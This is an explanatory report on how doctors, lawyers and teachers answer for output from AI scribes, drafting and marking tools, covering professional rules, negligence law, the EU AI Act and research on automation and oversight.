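# Professional responsibility for AI tools in medicine, law and teaching, and the part experts play in shaping them

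## What it means for a professional to answer for an AI tool

Doctors, lawyers and teachers now use AI systems to draft documents they used to write themselves, such as clinic notes, letters to courts and sets of marks. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more of it. Whoever signs, files or returns a draft answers for its contents. This principle is older than AI. A consultant answers for a letter her secretary typed, and a partner in a law firm answers for a trainee's research.

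In medicine, the common case is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and turns the transcript into a medical note. Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, describes using one in her family practice in Camden, New Jersey. One of her patients had metastatic cancer and did not believe it, although she, his oncologist and his surgeon had all told him. The scribe recorded as fact that he had been misdiagnosed. Gordon reads every note before she clicks "sign" because she is responsible for it. Most scribe companies have doctors accept that liability in a user agreement.

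*Sanctions Frameworks for AI-Related Misconduct* (Baggs, 2026), a London law firm's survey of sanctions, describes an insolvency case of May 2026 in which the international firm Pinsent Masons sent the court a letter citing statutory authorities that an AI tool had made up and nobody had checked. When the court queried the reference, the firm replied with a second AI-drafted letter. The judge considered contempt proceedings but did not pursue them, and described the episode as a "public admonishment" of the firm and the solicitors involved.

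At Wensleydale School in Yorkshire, an AI system marks mock exams in subjects with long written answers, at about 45p an answer. Staff also mark the same papers, so their workload has gone up during the trial, according to Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*. The teachers' check is the most thorough of the three, but it takes up all the time the tool was meant to save.

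### What makes these occupations professions

Definitions of a profession vary, but four features matter for AI. The first is specialised knowledge that clients cannot judge. Patients can spot errors about their own lives in a letter, but they can seldom spot medical errors. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a patient, a healthcare professional, who spotted a misdiagnosis in an AI summary. Most clients could not have done that, so the law and the professions make the expert responsible for checking.

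The other features follow from the first. A professional needs a licence, or at least works under a code of conduct. A professional also owes clients a duty of care, which courts usually measure against what a competent colleague would have done. A body that includes members of the profession can discipline those who fall short, and in serious cases end their careers. In England the General Medical Council regulates doctors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority solicitors and the Bar Standards Board barristers.

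Teachers fit this description less well. In England their regulator, the Teaching Regulation Agency, is part of the Department for Education. It deals with serious misconduct and leaves poor performance to employers. Scotland's regulator, the General Teaching Council, is independent of government. Courts in the United States have mostly refused to hear claims for "educational malpractice", so pupils who are taught or marked badly have much less recourse than patients or clients.

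Other people also direct more of a teacher's work. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, has issued guidance that lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, provided AI is never the sole or primary marker. HeadTopics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* quotes a critic at a London school who points out that teachers have had no training for this and that the guidance does not restrict which tools they use. New Zealand's education minister wants the state qualifications authority to be able to use automated marking by 2028, even for work that schools have traditionally assessed themselves. The Otago Daily Times' *AI should assist teachers, not replace them* reports that a paper for the secondary teachers' union calls for accountability for marks to stay with human teachers. If both proposals are adopted, teachers will answer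 for marks given by a system that the state chose.

The difference is one of degree, since many doctors and lawyers are employees too. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) describes a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, who corrects notes written by an AI scribe his employer rolled out. He finds the scribe "not super useful".

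### User, overseer and contributor

Three roles are easy to confuse, because one person can hold all of them in the same week.

The user answers for a single output, such as a note, a filing or a pupil's mark. Gordon is a user when she signs. Guidance for clinicians mostly addresses this role. For instance, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) gives timely review of all AI summaries as an example of how clinicians manage the risk.

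The overseer chooses a tool for an institution and monitors it once it is in use. The overseer may be a hospital's chief clinical information officer, a law firm's managing partner, a headteacher or a government department. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* addresses the people who adopt scribes for health and care services. An overseer can fail even when no user has done anything wrong. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general looked at tests of scribes that the provincial government had recommended, and found wrong, incomplete and invented information in the results. The tests used only two simulated consultations, which is limited evidence, but a buyer could have run the same test in an afternoon.

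The contributor helps to build or test the model. Developers pay some experts to write test questions or grade answers. Others contribute without much noticing. Abridge, the company behind Kaiser's scribe, told reporters that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after it releases a model, so the psychotherapist who corrects a note also gives the company evidence about its product. Similarly, a founder of the marking tool Class Companion told The Wall Street Journal that teachers can train the AI by overriding its grades (*Teachers use AI to grade student work. It's harsher than they are*).

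Stewardship means a professional's continuing responsibility for an AI tool in their field: choosing it, checking its output, reporting its faults and helping to shape it.

The roles matter most when something goes wrong. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI summary in his record contained false diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and probable angina, along with a list of drugs, and attributed the source document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A human reviewer at the practice noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. An NHS representative called this a one-off human error, which accurately describes the user's part. Another NHS worker told Nolan that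 such errors are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries, a remark that concerns the people who built the tool and those who bought it.

### Terms

Several words recur in the literature, often loosely. Here they have these meanings.

- Hallucination: false content that an AI model presents as fact. Example: a scribe wrote up a neurological examination that never took place, one of the errors in AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are 'frequent'*.
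- Decision support: software that advises a professional, who keeps the decision. Example: a scribe adds a plausible diagnosis of its own to a referral letter, a scenario from Ahpra's *Case studies*, which the Australian regulator of health practitioners wrote for its registrants. The doctor may have bought a note-taker and acquired an adviser.
- Verification: checking an AI output against a source or examination independent of the tool before relying on it. Example: a solicitor opens the cited case in a law report. Asking the same chatbot whether the case exists does not count.
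- Human oversight: an arrangement in which a person can monitor, correct or overrule an AI system. Example: a school lets its teachers change any mark that the software suggests.
- Automation bias: the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the system fails to flag. Example: a radiologist passes over a shadow because the software did not outline it.
- Over-reliance: following AI advice that is wrong. Example: a teacher enters the 62% that a marking tool proposes for an essay worth 97%. (Those are real figures. The Wall Street Journal gave three early tools an essay that its teacher had marked at 97%; one returned 62%, another 85%, and the third 97% and later 100%.)
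- Under-reliance: rejecting AI advice that is right. Example: a doctor dismisses a correct warning about two drugs because the last few warnings were false.
- Deskilling: loss of a professional skill through reliance on a tool that performs it. Example: a teacher who has stopped marking no longer knows what a borderline script looks like. The New Zealand union paper fears something close to this, since it describes marking as the way the profession learns its standards.

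Human oversight and verification are easy to confuse. The practice in Nolan's story had oversight, and its reviewer had even found the error. A warning to distrust the tool may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

### Why the errors are hard to see

A language model writes text piece by piece, at each step picking a continuation that its training has made likely. The result has the headings, abbreviations and phrasing of the documents it imitates. When the model lacks a fact, the same process produces something in the right form, so an invented court judgment still has two parties, a court and a year. A model's false sentences look like the true ones around them, so they lack the visible carelessness that often warns readers about a careless human draft.

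A doctor cannot examine a patient by telephone. Yet when Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes for *One note in three*, two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Medical notes usually have such a section, and the product filled it from what the patient had said.

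In a preprint, Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for suspected errors and kept 5,898 that it rated important. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. Two clinicians who judged samples of these blind upheld 32 of 33. So the errors are real, but the rate is much less certain. When the researchers gave the reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with a failure ranges from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. The study involved no real patients, and the scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have prevented some of the invented names and dates.

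Many errors are smaller than an invented examination and harder to see. A patient in England was wrongly told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after an AI scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026). In *AI scribes in practice*, from the Australian medical insurer Avant, doctors mention a missing "not" before "have epilepsy" and a breast cancer recorded on the wrong side. The sentences containing these errors still read well. A reader can catch an omission only by remembering what the patient said.

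Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports a study in which researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. The models' marks matched the human markers' poorly. They gave weak essays higher marks than the humans did and strong essays lower ones, and in one case the gap was 40 marks out of 100. A teacher might still think the models reliable, because they were fairly consistent when they marked the same essay twice. Newer models may do better.

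A professional also cannot safely assume that a tool which handles hard cases well will handle easy ones, as they can with a junior colleague. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that they succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

Checking an AI tool's output takes more work in some professions than in others. A lawyer can look up a citation in a public source in minutes. A teacher has to read the essay again, which is most of the work of grading it. A doctor checking an AI scribe's note would have to go back to the conversation, but most scribe companies delete the recording after a set period, so in practice the doctor often relies on memory at the end of a full clinic.

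None of this shows that AI drafts are worse than human ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a vendor and rest on a single yes-or-no rating, but they suggest that physicians' notes often contain hallucinations too.

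### The central question

Can the person whom a profession holds responsible for AI output also check it well enough, in the time that the workplace allows?

Clinicians may not always check an AI tool's notes properly. Eileen Kim, a physician and informatics specialist whom Gordon interviewed, describes an overburdened doctor who has no time to review the notes carefully. Errors in the notes then pass into the chart, where another AI tool reads and spreads them. *If clinicians could be held liable for AI errors* (Smith and Ives, 2026) reports on a workshop for British health and care regulators and service users, where participants feared that employers would use the time saved to see more patients and leave too little for checking. Sometimes the patient has to catch the error. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes an Australian woman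 who read in her urologist's letter that she was microdosing a drug she had never taken. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not determine how the claim had got in.

These are anecdotes and fears, and Healthwatch England's 44 patient stories came from people who chose to send them. An answer requires combining several kinds of evidence.

Codes, statutes and guidance set out professionals' duties, but don't establish whether anyone can fulfil them. Legal and philosophical arguments address whether it is fair to blame a person who had little control over the tool. Experiments provide the most direct evidence of how well professionals check AI output. Researchers show experts output containing errors the researchers have already identified, and count how many the experts miss. But the participants know they are in a study, and they don't face the time pressure of having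 patients waiting. Trials in working clinics and classrooms restore that pressure, but the researchers usually don't know the right answer in every case.

Court and disciplinary records prove that particular failures happened, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they cover only the failures that somebody noticed and pursued. Surveys and testimony are the best source on pressure from employers, though people may not report their own habits accurately. Studies of hospitals, firms and schools can show whether an institution gives its staff the time, training and authority to check an AI tool's output. Developers' documents are often the only record of what contributing experts did and how the company used their work, but the company decides what goes into them.

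## What professional rules and the law require

The rules that make professionals answerable for AI output give little detail about how much checking is enough, which a solicitor or doctor short of time needs to know. American legal ethics has the most developed guidance on this.

### How much an American lawyer must check

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, writes model rules of conduct that nearly every state has adopted in some version. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the existing duties in those rules apply to lawyers who use generative AI and adds no new ones. ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, and state bars and courts may take a different view, according to JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*.

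Most checking of AI output falls under the duty of competence. Lawyers need a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become AI experts. They must also give its output an "appropriate degree" of independent verification or review. The committee set no fixed amount because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks for ideas can check lightly, especially with a legal product that has proved reliable in the lawyer's own past work. A lawyer may not rely on the tool alone for tasks that need a lawyer's personal judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim.

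The committee's most useful example is a lawyer who has a tool summarise a large number of long contracts. She can read a smaller set herself and compare them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest. This saves time, but the committee did not specify how many contracts she should read, and the number matters a great deal. If the tool gets one contract in 100 badly wrong, a lawyer who checks 20 has about an 82% chance of seeing no such error (0.99²⁰). She would have to read about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%.

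Lawyers have less discretion with court documents. Under the duty of candour, they must review AI output before filing it and correct its errors, including misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and the omission of controlling authority (precedent that binds the court). A lawyer can find invented cases by opening every case cited, but she has to redo at least some of the research to find a binding case that the tool left out.

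Confidentiality limits what a lawyer may enter into an AI tool. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's information might surface in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The Florida Bar also recommends getting consent before disclosing confidential information to an outside AI program, as JD Supra notes. The duty of communication does not require lawyers to disclose every use of AI, but they must tell a client who asks. They should also consult the client when the output will influence a significant decision, for instance when they rely on a tool to predict the outcome of a case.

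Under the duty of supervision, partners and managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits, train people in them and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff comply. A firm that buys a tool from an outside company must also check how that company handles client data.

Fee rules affect whether lawyers are paid for checking a tool's work. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes getting a tool to draft a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time it takes to review the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A firm that charges a fixed fee bears the cost of checking. The committee also warned that a firm may be acting unreasonably if it charges the same fixed fee for work that AI has made much quicker.

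Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* reports that bar regulators in several states, including California, New York and Pennsylvania, had issued their own guidance by 2024. Since then, rule-makers have mostly added detail on particular points. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it in their filings but requires them to review the content thoroughly before submitting it. The ethics committee for the State Bar of Texas addressed many of the same issues as the ABA in its Opinion 705 of February 2025. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6 covers software that records and summarises client conversations, the legal counterpart of the AI scribe, and calls for the client's consent and a check on accuracy.

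In August 2025, federal rule-makers released a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. It would require machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness to meet the reliability test for expert testimony. None of these additions quantifies the "appropriate degree".

### Careless use and failure to use

A regulator can discipline a professional even if no one was harmed. A client or patient who wants compensation usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the professional breached the duty of care and so caused foreseeable harm. Few such cases about AI have reached the English courts. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how existing law would deal with them. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, is a government-backed initiative that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, according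 to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

The statement runs to 130 pages, the Law Society Gazette reports, and covers unintended harm. It does not bind any court, though the taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The new statement's main conclusion is that English law needs no new regime for AI. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so the law treats it as a tool that somebody uses.

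Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's examples of careless use. One is adopting a system for client work without proper enquiries, particularly if the product is new or the supplier untested. Another is putting a client's confidential information into an insecure system. Professionals should also be able to explain to clients, at least broadly, how the AI works. The taskforce thinks a court is likely to find a professional negligent for failing to oversee the system's outputs, and that this oversight may include checking for errors and bias.

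Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) report in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that a barrister who leaves hallucinated authorities in written submissions breaches the duty of care and may be in contempt of court. The High Court dealt with real examples in *Ayinde* in 2025. Vos advises lawyers and judges both to check and to keep an audit trail showing that they have done so.

Professionals may also be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent peer would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the taskforce's three examples:

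- A radiologist does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding cancerous tumours and available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which no human team could practically review one by one.
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

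In the United States, the ABA's committee also thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use AI to do certain tasks competently.

These examples are hypothetical, and a claimant would need expert evidence of what competent professionals do. English courts judge doctors by the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case about injuries during electroconvulsive therapy. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In 1997, the House of Lords clarified in *Bolitho* that the opinion must also have a logical basis.

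*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains why that requirement matters for new technology. If custom alone set the standard, a doctor who adopted a better method would risk a claim whenever it went wrong, while colleagues who kept to the old method would be safe. Because of *Bolitho*, a patient can argue that usual practice has fallen behind. The fact that other doctors read scans without AI is therefore a good defence only while that practice makes sense.

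The duty to use AI can conflict with the duty to oversee it. In a hypothetical example that ignores false alarms, a radiologist reading scans alone finds 80 out of 100 cancers and a program finds 90. If she ignores the program, she may be negligent, since it is affordable and more accurate than she is. If she uses it, she has to oversee it, and they will eventually disagree. She will still find only 80 cancers if she always prefers her own reading, while always following the program would raise that to 90 but mean she was no longer overseeing it. She can find more than 90 only if she can tell in which disagreements the program is wrong.

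Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recognises this tension and says that *Bolam* will probably remain central, so a court would ask whether a responsible body of opinion supports what the radiologist did. She therefore knows which test she is likely to face, but it won't help her decide what to do with a particular scan until her profession settles how to handle disagreements with software.

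The solicitor with a million documents has an easier task than the radiologist because she can use the tool and check a sample, much as the ABA's committee suggests for contracts. A hospital can also test a radiology program on a sample, but the radiologist owes a duty to each patient whose scan she reads, and good average performance does not help a patient whose tumour she missed.

Claimants face difficulties too, because they must also show that the breach caused the harm. If they allege that a doctor should have used AI, the court needs to know what the AI would have found, and Clyde & Co warn that the parties may struggle to reproduce this. The firm advises clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible legal advice, but keeping these records takes time that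 the tool was supposed to save.

### What medical regulators ask

The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. They should also discuss the technology's uncertainties and limits with patients. The council recognises that many doctors have no part in developing or buying these tools, and it expects those who create, test or update them to remain responsible for that work once the tools are in use. It can discipline a doctor who helped to build a faulty product, but not the company that sold it.

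The council received only eight complaints about AI in 2025, each concerning a different doctor, and six more in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026. The numbers may be small because clinicians check AI output well, or because patients seldom learn that AI caused an error. Either way, discipline reaches very few of the people who use these tools.

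In the United States, state medical boards license doctors. In April 2024, their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a policy that guides the boards but does not bind them. Law360 reports that, under the policy, physicians remain responsible even when a hospital or other employer supplies the AI. Texas has gone further, and since September 2025 its law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates, to the medical board's standards, and to tell patients about its use.

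These rules assume that a physician will check what the software does, so they have little effect where no physician takes part. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) set up a working group to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision. In Utah, for example, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is going ahead with a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, although the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). The letter comes from campaigners who want boards to oppose such systems.

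The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some decision-support software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software does not count as a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets certain conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Other conditions exclude some software, including programs that analyse medical images, even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

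In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that clinicians need a plain-language account of how the software reaches its advice, the data behind it, its known limits and any missing information about the patient to carry out this review. It was also wary of software for urgent decisions, because clinicians in a hurry have little time to weigh the advice and are more prone to automation bias. The FDA relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026. For instance, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

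The FDA's condition gives clinicians the means to check a tool's advice, but the agency does not monitor whether they do. The condition is also hard to apply to language models. A chatbot can explain its advice fluently and cite references, but the explanation can also contain hallucinations, so a clinician would still have to open the references or go back to the patient.

AI scribes often fall outside device regulation. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has confirmed that it does not regulate some products that transcribe consultations, summarise them or draft letters for a clinician's review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. These products are not regulated as devices partly because a clinician reviews their output, so the clinician is checking the work of a product that no device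 regulator has examined.

Clinicians have little guidance on how to do this reviewing. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*, describe a February 2026 workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators. They found existing guidance was limited and addressed only a few disciplines, such as doctors and radiographers. The 38 participants included 17 service users and 16 people from regulators. Practising clinicians were absent because another body was holding separate events for them, so the workshop is better evidence of what regulators and patients want than of what clinicians find hard.

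Many participants thought professionals already had the right principles. One group compared scribes to Dictaphones, because a doctor who dictated notes for someone else to type always had to check them before signing. Clinicians lacked help in applying this principle to particular tools. A participant from a regulator feared that guidance written to cover every kind of AI would become so generic that it "stops saying anything". Participants also wanted training throughout a clinician's career, with protected time to do it, and clear routes for reporting faults. One who trains staff in an NHS trust said they had been allowed to look at Microsoft's Copilot but not to use it.

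Smith and colleagues suggest that regulators say publicly that AI should meet safety and efficacy standards before clinicians receive it. Clinicians could then reasonably expect that somebody had tested the tool, and complain if nobody had. The Dictaphone comparison shows why this would help. Some of the AI scribes in Fox and colleagues' study added a plausible physical examination, which a typist who mishears a word does not usually do. A doctor can also learn over the years which mistakes a particular typist makes, whereas a software update can change an AI scribe's mistakes overnight.

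### Who should be liable in medicine

The hardest case is one where everyone using the tool acted reasonably. For example, a clinician relies on a well-tested system, the system is wrong, and the patient is harmed. She will argue that relying on it was reasonable, and if the court agrees, the claim against her fails.

The patient could also sue the NHS trust or the developer. A trust owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it is unlikely to escape liability simply by blaming a defective tool. It could then try to recover the damages from the developer, through an indemnity in its contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Suing the developer directly is harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but Clyde & Co doubt that it covers pure software. A chatbot might not count as a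 product, even if a scanner containing AI does. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product.

Berz argues for moving some of the burden to the people who design, approve and endorse these systems. She starts from the standard of care, which depends on what a human decision-maker can reasonably understand and act on. A clinician who knows only that a tool outperforms the average doctor cannot tell whether it suits a particular patient, because a tool that does well overall may do badly for a minority group.

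Berz therefore proposes two requirements. Before a hospital adopts a tool, its staff must have enough information to judge where it works, and an institution must have validated it. Once the tool is in use, each output must come with enough explanation for a doctor to interpret it. Under this proposal, the law can require a doctor to use the tool or rely on it only when both requirements are met. Berz also wants courts to draw conclusions against a developer or hospital that fails to keep or disclose records within its control, so that nobody gains from running a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

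Berz's proposal is more modest than making developers pay for every error. It shifts "part of the justificatory burden" but keeps the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker. Under her scheme, a doctor could ignore an unvalidated tool without legal risk, but would risk liability by accepting a validated tool's advice without thinking.

There are good reasons to leave liability mainly with clinicians. They are usually the last people to see both the output and the patient, and only they can notice that a plausible note describes an illness the patient doesn't have. Liability gives them a reason to read the note. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general chatbot, and a company liable for harm from all of them might withdraw useful tools or charge more than users can afford. Patients also benefit from having an identifiable defendant with insurance or an employer behind them,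 because otherwise they would have to prove a fault in someone else's software.

This argument is strongest for errors that a clinician can see. It is much weaker when the scribe company has deleted the recording, or when the error appears only in the system's performance across thousands of patients, which no individual doctor can observe. In those cases, liability gives the clinician a reason to check but no way to do so, while the developer or hospital has the data and could act on it.

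Respondents whose views Patient Safety Learning reproduces disagree about whether liability should fall on the professional, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer. The MHRA's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, favoured sharing responsibility. In September 2026 it recommended that contracts between manufacturers and providers set out what each must do to control risk, partly so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN reports.

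The commission also wants new models to start under close supervision and regulators to monitor them for as long as they are in use. On publication day, the government promised only to respond formally in due course, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Clearer contracts would settle whether a trust or its supplier pays, but a doctor who signed a false note would still have to explain it to the General Medical Council.

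### What teachers must do, and who makes them

Education ministries use similar language about responsibility but attach fewer consequences to it. England's Department for Education lets schools choose their own tools and expects staff to check AI-generated material for accuracy and suitability. The person who produced a document and their school remain responsible for the final version. Australia's education ministers adopted a national framework in 2023 under which teachers and school leaders keep control of decisions that AI supports and remain accountable for them. In the United States, the Department of Education wrote to schools in July 2025 that educators should lead AI projects that use federal money, but states license teachers and set their standards.

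Little of this is enforceable against a teacher. The guidance on AI from England's Department for Education is not statutory. A teacher who enters a few AI-generated marks without checking them would normally answer to the headteacher, not to the Teaching Regulation Agency. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, does not inspect AI use separately, but its inspectors can consider how AI affects pupils. Parents who think a chatbot marked their child's homework badly can complain to the school, and the complaint often goes no further.

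Marks that count towards a qualification are the main exception. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker does not comply with its rules. For coursework that teachers mark, the Joint Council for Qualifications' ban on AI as the sole or primary marker has some force, because exam boards can investigate malpractice and warn staff, require training or bar them from exam work. This system does not cover mock exams like those at Wensleydale School, nor does it cover homework, feedback and school reports, which together make up most of a teacher's marking.

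Even the coursework rule, which settles who must be the main marker, leaves open how closely that person must read the work. A teacher who sees the AI's mark first and then skims the essay may believe she has marked it herself, and an exam board would struggle to show that she hadn't.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

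Article 26 covers users such as hospitals and schools, which the Act calls deployers. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, along with "the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far to fine its public bodies.

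The Act therefore obliges the institution to equip the person who checks the software's output, which most professional codes do not do. A teacher without authority to change the software's marks could not be a proper overseer under Article 26. It is less clear whether "support" includes enough time, since the Act does not mention minutes per essay or patients per clinic.

The Act also covers the three professions unevenly. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide admissions, so many marking tools will fall under these duties. It covers medical AI mostly through the law on medical devices, which leaves out a note-taker that does not count as a device. In law, the list includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, but not a solicitor's research tool.

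None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a European teacher or doctor must rely mainly on national law, professional codes and whatever their employer chooses to provide.

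| Profession | Who must check | What | To what standard | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The lawyer who advises or files; partners supervise | Citations, facts, legal analysis and missing authority | In the US, an "appropriate degree" for the tool and task, with review before filing; in England, reasonable care and skill | Courts; state bars in the US; the Solicitors Regulation Authority and Bar Standards Board in England |
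| Medicine | The clinician who signs or decides; the employer selects tools and trains staff | Notes, advice and their fit with the patient | In England, a practice that responsible colleagues accept and that has a logical basis; in the US, the physician keeps responsibility | Courts; the General Medical Council in the UK; state medical boards in the US |
| Teaching (England) | The teacher who gives the mark or uses the material | Marks, feedback and teaching material | Professional judgement; AI may not be the sole or primary marker of coursework | Mainly the employer; exam boards for coursework; the Teaching Regulation Agency for serious misconduct |

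## Can someone be responsible for work they cannot fully check?

Professional rules and the law can hold a person responsible for AI output that she could not realistically check in full. Critics say this is unfair to her, and also dangerous, because everyone else assumes that somebody is checking. Engineers and psychologists had much the same argument about control rooms and cockpits forty years ago.

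### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to operators of industrial plants and aircraft when computers take over routine work. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can, and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

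People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when it is broken. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but found that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

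Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one by the time he has to step in. He then has to deal with an unusual fault, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also worried about later generations of operators, who would not have learned the job by doing it manually, as the first people to monitor automated plants had.

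Bainbridge argued that a company gives an operator an impossible task when it installs a computer because it makes better decisions than he does, and then asks him to check those decisions. He cannot follow them in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A radiologist whose software finds more cancers than she does is in a similar position.

Some of this applies to AI drafts better than the rest. A doctor reading notes sets her own pace and finds something new in each one, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly. A lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist without being a better researcher than the software. But judging a result by whether it looks acceptable works only if systems fail obviously, as Bainbridge thought they should, and language models' errors usually aren't obvious.

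She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A hospital that took this advice would have doctors write some of their own notes and count that time as part of the cost of the AI scribe.

### Who takes the blame

After an accident, such an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", a term introduced in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

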